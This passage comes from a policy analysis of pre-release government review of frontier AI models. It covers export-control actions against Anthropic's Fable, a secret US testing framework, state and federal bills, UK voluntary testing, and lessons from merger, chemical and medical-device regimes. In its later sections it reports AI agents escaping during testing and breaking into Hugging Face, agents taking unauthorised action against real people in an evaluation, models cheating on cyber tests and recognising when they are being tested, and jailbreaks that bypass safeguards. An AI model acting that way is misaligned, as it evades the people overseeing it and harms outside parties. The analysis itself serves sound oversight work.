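However, the Act doesn't fit a chatbot well. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, export rules can treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. But someone who uses Fable receives answers, not the model itself.

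An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says that a ban on access applies before the user has asked anything, so any controlled information the model might give in its answers doesn't exist yet. The Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone to such information does not count as releasing it. The department could instead have tried to control the model directly, but the category that would have covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

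The government would also have difficulty showing a link to weapons of mass destruction, since the reported bypass concerned hacking. It might answer that a model this capable could also help with biological weapons, and that Fable had safeguards for biology too. But it would still have to explain why a bypass that exposed minor software flaws created that danger.

A developer might also argue that a model's output is protected speech. American courts generally require a system for licensing speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge. The June letter would be hard to defend under those requirements, but whether they apply to AI models is unsettled. Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, so it did not make these arguments in court before the partial clearance.

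### The unpublished framework

A White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with the three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that smaller developers didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

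The White House decided not to publish its AI framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test and its thresholds are classified, but the framework was not. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the document was still changing.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The government could publish who decides, how long they have and how a company can object without revealing the questions. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made this distinction in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), saying there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

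*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out.

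On 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government said that releasing it could cause "grave damage to national security" and relied in part on an exemption that protects classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified, unless officials had since classified some of it. The framework was still unpublished in early November, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

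The list includes 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identified partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. Officials were therefore still choosing who got early access more than two months after GPT-5.6 reached the public. The government withheld the partners' names because they came from the companies' confidential customer lists. That may justify withholding the names, but a hospital that wants to become a trusted partner still cannot find out how to qualify.

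Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the framework's legal authority. The government pointed to a May draft of the executive order, which it also withheld.

Publishing the procedure would not solve every problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres that already do secret work for the government check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The checks would take extra time but would not require the government to reveal the test.

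### Was the government fast or arbitrary?

The Commerce Department defended the review by pointing to its speed. Benno Kass, the department's spokesman, said that "in just two weeks" it had protected security while keeping America ahead in AI. By comparison, a formal consultation under the GDPR can take 14 weeks, and the European Commission spent five months deciding whether to investigate OpenAI's escaped agents.

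The government was also flexible. It let more than 100 institutions use Mythos while it continued to discuss Fable, whereas a cruder law might have allowed only a full ban or a full release. Officials could also act on a warning that arrived after the launch, which they would have been unable to do if their review had ended on release day. Any system of prior review probably needs the power to act after release, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards while a model is in use.

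The published correspondence set no deadline for the department to answer Anthropic, and the ban would have continued beyond two weeks if the talks had stalled. The government could have acted quickly without such a broad ban by sending Anthropic the evidence and asking for a fix within 48 hours, with a suspension to follow if the company failed. Officials may have had a good reason for not waiting, but they haven't disclosed one.

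Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold. It adds that the government's bad relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether the decision was a safety measure or an attack on a company the government disliked. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military uses of the company's models.

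The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that it was not simply punishing Anthropic. But it made a request to OpenAI before launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order three days after launch. The difference could reflect the timing of the reported bypass, lessons from the first case or favouritism. If the government published its criteria and reasons, it would be easier to distinguish between these explanations, and the next developer would know what to fix.

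Weeks of government testing before the launch did not protect Anthropic from this reversal. If the bypass was serious, thousands of hours of testing had missed it, and a 30-day review could easily miss the next one. If it was minor, the testing did little for the company, because nobody had agreed beforehand which discoveries would justify withdrawing the model. A rule might, for instance, allow immediate suspension if a bypass exposed serious new flaws in hospital software, but give the developer a week to respond if it exposed only old and minor ones.

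Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department at least publish guidance on the threat and how a company could resolve it. Anthropic went further and said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have since proposed several versions of such a process.

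## What do US and UK lawmakers require or propose before a frontier model is released?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires a developer to wait for a regulator before release. Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, including power to stop a dangerous model, and most of their bills would also override the state laws. Britain still relies on voluntary testing.

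### The state laws

California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026. Like the vetoed S.B. 1047, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

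The imagined developer could therefore publish its report on 1 March and release the model a minute later, and nobody in the state government would have to read the report first. If its revenue were above $500 million a year, it would also have to summarise its findings on the model's hacking ability, but it could leave out the one-in-fifty figure if the summary wasn't misleading without it. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

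The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not include the prohibition. Illinois followed in 2026 with S.B. 315, which adds independent audits.

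The table draws mainly on FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by the time of release | Report on the model | Report on the model | Report on the model |
| Deadline for telling the state about a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
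| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Waiting period before release | None | None | None |

Under California's law, a loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury, although a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can be a reportable incident without either. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law.

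### Early compliance in California

So far, there is little evidence about compliance with S.B. 53. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, before the law took effect, so at least one large developer was ready, though publishing a framework doesn't prove that the company follows it.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

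This was an accusation, not an official finding. The Midas Project could make it only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model, which shows one benefit of publication. The case also shows a weakness in S.B. 53, because the law makes a company follow its own framework. The argument was therefore about what OpenAI had meant by its own wording, and a company with a vaguer framework would be harder to accuse.

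### The federal proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day it deployed the model anyway.

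U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June 2026. FPF found that its rules for frontier models closely follow the state laws, but the draft would also require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors.

On 23 July, lawmakers introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in earlier that month. The bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a power to shut models down. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is hurt.

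Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been working on another bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises Reuters' reporting. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

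Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many others in writing to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They called for binding safety standards set by the government and for compulsory independent evaluations before a developer deploys a model, inside or outside the company.

The table compares these proposals with the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined in June, described in the first section.

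| Proposal | Trigger | What reviewers receive | Clock | Power to stop a release | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Deployment of a model above 10^26 operations | Whatever the Energy Department requests, including weights | No deadline for the evaluation | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate | A developer that has met every request can apparently release |
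| Great American AI Act draft | New or substantially changed model | A public report | Report due by release | No special power; courts can enforce the rules | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | New or substantially changed model | A public report, with an unredacted copy for officials | Report due by release | Emergency order for imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead |
| Senate draft | The most advanced capabilities | Possibly proof of reasonable steps | No published deadline | Officials can block certain unsafe models | No published rule |
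| Framework examined by the Institute for Security and Technology | Planned release | Access for testing by CAISI | Fixed deadline | None | Release goes ahead |
| ARI letter | Internal or external deployment | Access for an independent evaluation | None proposed | Enforcement of binding standards | Not addressed |

The framework in the fifth row is separate from the Great American AI Act draft, though both date from around June 2026. CAISI's tests are compulsory in the framework, while the draft's federal testing programme is voluntary.

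Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested a review of up to 30 days. How much this would protect the public depends on whether the developer could release the model after 30 days if the review weren't finished.

### One release under two bills

Suppose the imagined developer has earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. The FRONTIER Act would class it as a "large" developer and require it to publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor once a year and register with the Commerce Department. The bill would forbid large developers to develop or deploy a frontier model without registering, but the form covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing authority, officials couldn't refuse a registration on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

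The developer publishes its report on 1 March and releases the model the same day. On 6 March a researcher finds a method that bypasses the filter every time, and shows that the model can then build a worm capable of shutting down hundreds of hospitals. The commerce secretary could then suspend the model with a provisional order. The secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent.

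If the secretary serves the order on 8 March, the developer has until 18 March to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses on 22 April at the latest, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

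The order must describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order, and any fix that would be enough. The June letter that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 included none of these.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, officials could have learned about the danger earlier. In January the Energy Department could have asked for the weights and tested the model with and without its filter. It might have found the one-in-fifty failure rate, and perhaps the method that works every time. But the bill requires developers only to take part in the programme and doesn't require their models to pass a test. The developer could apparently still have released the model on 1 March if it had handed over everything the department asked for.

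The department could unintentionally delay a release, because the bill sets no limit on its requests. If the department asked for the training data on 25 February and the developer needed two weeks to assemble it, the release would slip to 11 March. A second request could delay the release again.

Under one bill, officials may learn of a danger before release but have no power to act on it. The other bill gives them that power, but they may not learn of the danger in time. The Senate draft might let officials both examine models before release and block them, depending on who does the testing. Klobuchar wants developers to test their models with government experts, and Stan describes control of the tests as the main point of dispute.

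### How dangerous must a model be?

The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary stop a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. California uses much the same figures. Anthropic's draft bill would also limit blocking to imminent risks on this scale.

A worm that did $300 million of damage would fall below this high threshold. So would three separate attacks that did $400 million each, because the bill doesn't add incidents together. The secretary can act before any damage occurs, but must explain in writing why a particular model makes such a disaster likely enough to act on. The bypass reported in June would not have justified an order under this bill if Anthropic was right that it exposed only minor software flaws.

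Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop models, and the disagreement put a Senate deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. This is consistent with the company's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, since a developer can support blocking releases in an emergency and still oppose a regulator that decides on every release.

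Outside the emergency powers, the FRONTIER Act sets a much weaker standard. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A model can pass the bill's test even if its developer skips a precaution worth its cost. In the earlier example, a $200 million precaution would have reduced expected harm from $1 billion to $200 million. If the model's expected benefits were $5 billion, they would exceed the $1 billion in expected harm and the model would pass without the precaution, but society would be $600 million worse off. This definition therefore permits more avoidable risk as a model's expected benefits increase.

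The verification organisation must report at least every six months, but it doesn't have to report before each release. A developer assessed in January could release a new model in March, before its next report in July. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment after a major change, but the developer doesn't have to hold the model back while the assessors work.

If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The imagined developer is too small to have such an organisation watching it, so officials would have to learn of its faulty filter from the published report, the company, a rival or a researcher.

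### Objections to the proposals

One objection is that a review before release would delay useful products and help foreign competitors. If a model earns $5 million a day, a 30-day review costs its developer $150 million. In the earlier worked example, a review could be worthwhile even at that cost. Obernolte and Trahan's bill avoids the problem by requiring no wait, but it therefore does little to catch a fault before customers get the model.

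Smaller companies worry that only the largest can afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act deals with this fairly well by adding duties as companies grow. A start-up that trains a model above 10^26 operations has to publish a report and disclose incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor until it passes $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. But a small company with fewer duties can build a model as dangerous as a large one's. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if more efficient training means dangerous models need less computing.

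Political misuse is a more serious concern after the June letter to Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary, a political appointee, decides whether to stop a model. The secretary must consult the department's AI security chief but can ignore the advice. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists the protections: the secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, a federal court can review it, and Congress receives a copy of each order.

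These are improvements, but except for constitutional claims, no judge can review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. A secretary who wanted to hurt a company could take its new model off the market for up to 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the decision in an ordinary appeal. The secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but the company might already have lost out to a competitor. Allowing a judge to suspend a baseless order within a week would reduce this danger.

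The bill also makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used export law to restrict a model on those grounds, a company could ask a court to set the restriction aside. But an administration could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as concern about a foreign customer.

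The bill treats releasing a model's weights, which lets anyone download and run the model, as a substantial modification. The developer would therefore have to publish a new report even if the model was already available online. An emergency order would also cover modified versions of the model, and models trained largely on the original's output after the order.

But an order can't delete copies from thousands of computers. It binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it might not bind a stranger in another country who has already downloaded the weights. For models with downloadable weights, a power to act after release is much less useful than a check beforehand. None of the proposals in the table has a separate, stricter procedure for these models.

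### Would federal law replace the state laws?

Developers would prefer one national set of rules to fifty state ones, and most of the federal proposals would preempt (override) some state law. Broad preemption is unpopular, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

The Great American AI Act draft proposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would have overridden a law that requires developers in California to publish summaries of their training data. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of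 advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the ban. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning the publication of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and set rules for state purchases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that the narrower preemption and strong auditing rules "should inspire confidence".

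The ban is narrower in subject but has no end date. It would override the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would probably also stop states from introducing prior review, because the second area includes any requirement to obtain outside approval as a condition of release. The bill itself doesn't require prior review. ARI's letter instead proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed.

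A model released in Texas is immediately available in California, and fifty separate state reviews would be impractical. This is a good argument for national rules, but it supports replacing state reviews with a federal one more than it supports ending them without a replacement.

### The bills after the November elections

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, had hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill requires developers to report a model's escape but sets no minimum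 standard for preventing one.

In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed party leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill looked more likely to pass, and Semafor reported in September that it might appear within a week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

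Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again. The new majority may be more willing to regulate, but it will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. It will probably be less willing to give up state laws in exchange for federal rules, which would remove one of the industry's main reasons to support a federal bill.

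Even if lawmakers agreed quickly, the FRONTIER Act would take time to have its full effect. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the emergency powers could apply immediately, but large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. The verification organisations would start even later, because the department would first have to write the rules for licensing them.

### Britain's decision against compulsory testing

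Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. But in December 2026 the business secretary rejected mandatory testing, so developers still decide whether to give the UK AI Security Institute access to a model before release.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests voluntary. The institute already examines leading models, including Fable 5 before its launch, and companies may share more with researchers who can't punish them. Most of the leading developers are American, so a company that disliked a British rule could release its model everywhere else first, leaving British hospitals without it while criminals abroad could already use it.

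But voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most, such as when a developer expects a bad result or is racing a competitor. The developer can then give the testing institute three days instead of three weeks, or no access at all. The regulator that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed would remove that choice. A more modest law could require developers to give the testing institute access for a fixed period before a British release, without letting it block the model. This would add little work for companies that already submit to testing, and it would keep them from losing time to a rival that refuses.

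## Can a regulator judge a frontier model in time?

Proposals for a review before release often give officials about 30 days, with little evidence that this is enough. American companies already have to wait for officials before they complete a large merger, make a new chemical or sell many kinds of medical device. These regimes show how a mandatory waiting period works and what happens to it when the regulator falls behind.

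### Mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice of large acquisitions, then wait, usually for 30 days. Whether they must notify depends on the value of the deal and, in some cases, the size of the companies. Unlike consultation under the GDPR, notification doesn't depend on a company's own judgment of whether its plans are harmless, so officials receive many filings for harmless deals. The FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 transactions.

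Officials opened an initial investigation into about 9.7% of the deals and issued a "second request", a demand for many more documents, in 41 cases (2.1%). After a second request, the companies have to wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied with it. If the agencies take no action by then, the deal can close. The agencies acted against 18 deals that year, including 16 that the companies had notified them about. In eight of the 18, the companies dropped or restructured their plans after officials raised concerns.

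It is sensible for a regulator with a small staff to review every file briefly and a few at length, but the brief reviews have to be good. In 2021 the number of notified deals more than doubled, from 1,637 to 3,520, while the share that received a second request fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. The figures don't show whether the extra deals were mostly harmless or whether an agency with twice the files and the same 30 days let some bad ones through.

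Congress required review before mergers because companies often completed them before officials could assess them, and courts were then reluctant to break up the merged company. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download is similarly hard to undo. But merger officials broadly know what they are looking for, which gives them a large advantage over AI regulators. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI model, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

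### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The EPA can extend the review to 180 days. Unlike a merging company, the manufacturer must wait for the EPA's decision even if the time runs out.

The EPA completed 1,163 reviews of new chemicals between 2017 and 2022, and GAO found that it typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, between 53% and 90% of the reviews took 181 days or more. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* explains that the agency often gets the applicant's permission to exceed the limit. Applicants may not feel very free to refuse while the agency is still deciding on their product.

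Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog of submissions at 571 on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. At that pace, the EPA would need about 18 years to clear it. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), which uses a different count, reports that 307 of 453 chemicals under review had waited for more than a year. The council is a trade group that wants faster decisions, but the official record supports its complaint about delays.

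Backlogs can delay even a lighter review procedure. Chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less can qualify for a 30-day review, but the EPA acknowledged that some of these applications had been backlogged for many months.

Deadlines can also put pressure on staff. The EPA's inspector general investigated after internal complaints that the agency was putting the 90-day limit ahead of safety. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process* reports that the inspector general found no evidence that the limit was an explicit performance standard for staff, but did find too few staff and no standard procedures for some key tasks.

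In roughly the first half of 2026, the EPA found only 13 substances or microorganisms "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", according to Beveridge & Diamond. In every other review it completed, it found a possible unreasonable risk, so it has to issue an order regulating the substance. The reviews could be catching a lot of danger. Officials could also be cautious because people would blame them for clearing a harmful chemical, while few people hear about a useful one that was never made.

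### Medical devices, and why drug approval fits AI badly

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two main routes for medical devices. For clearance, a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The highest-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves, need full approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year and fully approves a few dozen new ones. The FDA's review clock stops while it waits for a company to supply missing information.

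| | Large mergers | New chemicals | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 30 days, and longer after a second request | 90 days, or 180 with an extension | 90 days for clearance, 180 for full approval |
| Volume | 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025 | 571 submissions waiting in June 2026 | Roughly 3,000 clearances and a few dozen full approvals a year |
| If officials are late | The deal can close | The manufacturer keeps waiting | The company keeps waiting |

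A device company can also send the FDA questions before it applies, for example about how to design a trial. The FDA aims to reply in writing within about 70 days, often with a meeting, and the company can keep working in the meantime. This is a more formal version of what Ireland's Data Protection Commission does with planned AI products. The process seems well suited to frontier developers, who could find out before they finish training which tests officials want.

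Clearance by comparison also looks attractive for AI because many releases are modest upgrades, but a series of them could add up to a large increase in capability without a full review. If a regulator cleared any model that was no more than 10% better at hacking than the last one it had cleared, the tenth upgrade could be 2.6 times as good as the original.

Full approval has deeper problems. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on the results of required experiments, and gives four reasons why a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly.

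A frontier model is hard to define as a product. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, while a developer can change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards in an afternoon. People also disagree about which harms to expect from a model, so officials can't choose what to measure in the way they choose blood pressure for a drug trial. A drug's side effects mostly affect the patient who takes it, but a model can harm those who never used it, such as the hospital in the earlier example that a model helped to shut down. Responsibility is also divided among the developer, the companies that build on its model and the people who use it.

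These are good arguments against copying drug approval, but they are weaker against a narrower review. Officials could check one defined version of a model for a few severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, without certifying it as safe for every purpose. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties.

### The people who would do the testing

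Frontier AI would produce far fewer files than mergers or chemicals. If the roughly five frontier developers in the United States each released a model every two months, a regulator would get 30 files a year. With a 30-day review, it would have an average of two or three open at once. The difficulty is that each file takes a lot of work and rivals tend to release at about the same time.

CAISI (now CAISSI) has a budget of $15 million for fiscal 2026, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI spent nothing on computing. CAISI can get some help from other agencies, and by May 2026 its taskforce on national security testing included people from more than ten of them, according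 to NIST. Its agreements with developers also allow tests in classified settings.

The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The institute says it also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. When the Commission set it up in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators, and only one of the Office's five units worked on AI safety. Developers can send the Office their test results on the day of release, so it has no guaranteed time to run its own tests first.

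The British institute's funding seems to make a difference. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish. CAISI also appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government had the model taken offline in June, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers made.

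CAISI is also poorly protected from politics. In April the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Senator Budd urged two White House officials in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The ban can't have been total, because NIST lists later assessments of Chinese models.

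Little is publicly known about how long pre-release tests last. Anthropic described weeks of work with outside testers on Fable 5. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months, so a 30-day review would have missed them.

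### What a short test can miss

Even if the model doesn't change, a longer test will usually find more. Take the imagined developer's filter, which fails in about one attempt in fifty. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance of getting past the filter at least once is about 18% in ten attempts and about 98% in 200. An official who had time for only ten attempts would probably report that the filter worked, even though a criminal using a script to make 200 would almost certainly get through.

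The AI Security Institute found that an AI agent could solve harder tasks when it was allowed to use more computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A regulator that tests a model with a low computing limit may therefore clear it even though a well-funded attacker could make it do much more than the test showed.

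A model's abilities can also grow after release without retraining. They depend heavily on "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and check its own work. Evaluators have to experiment to find the scaffolding that works best, and thousands of customers will keep experimenting after the regulator has finished its review. Attackers also improve. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that creates universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that passed testing in January might have failed a month later.

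A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed test environment and tried to keep it from finding out where it was. The agent named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this could in principle behave well only while regulators are testing it.

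Models also cheat. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent finds the answer in a stray file instead of breaking into the target, its score overstates its skill, and somebody has to read what it did to detect this. IFP says this can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, which is hard to do properly in the last week of a 30-day review.

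A short test is still useful if it finds a serious danger. But a clean result from a short test deserves less trust, and a developer needs a clean result to release the model.

### When the test is the danger

Clean test results can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. In July 2026, during what the institute called a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

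The institute said that no harm resulted, but it could easily have gone worse. Anthropic, which made the model involved, Mythos 5, noted that the test had run with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Testers often have good reasons for both choices, since a strong filter hides some of what a model can do, and a model without internet access may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The institute announced security changes on 1 October and said that more work remained.

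When it later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they thought they were being tested. The drop might mean that the newer models are safer or that they are better at spotting a test, and a regulator would want to know which.

A law that required more bodies to do more testing of models with their safeguards removed would create more chances for this kind of accident. The law could reasonably require testers to meet containment rules too, including an outside check of the test environment before a dangerous model goes into it. This would use some of the review period or the budget.

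### Is release too late?

Developers use a model themselves before they sell it. Their staff and software agents may use it for weeks or months, with access to the company's code and computers, while a regulator whose duties begin at release knows nothing about it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, escaped during testing.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 suggests that it takes this stage seriously. Axios reported on 18 August that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35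 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular step. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

This makes it harder to argue that review before internal use is impractical, because OpenAI, a leading developer, has adopted it voluntarily and survived an 11-day halt. But OpenAI decides what counts as enough evidence and can relax the rule if a competitor gets ahead. A regulator could ask for the same safety case at the same point, with little extra paperwork. Whether the regulator should also be able to block internal use is a harder question, because the company's researchers may need the model to find out what is wrong with it.

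### Earlier and repeated reviews

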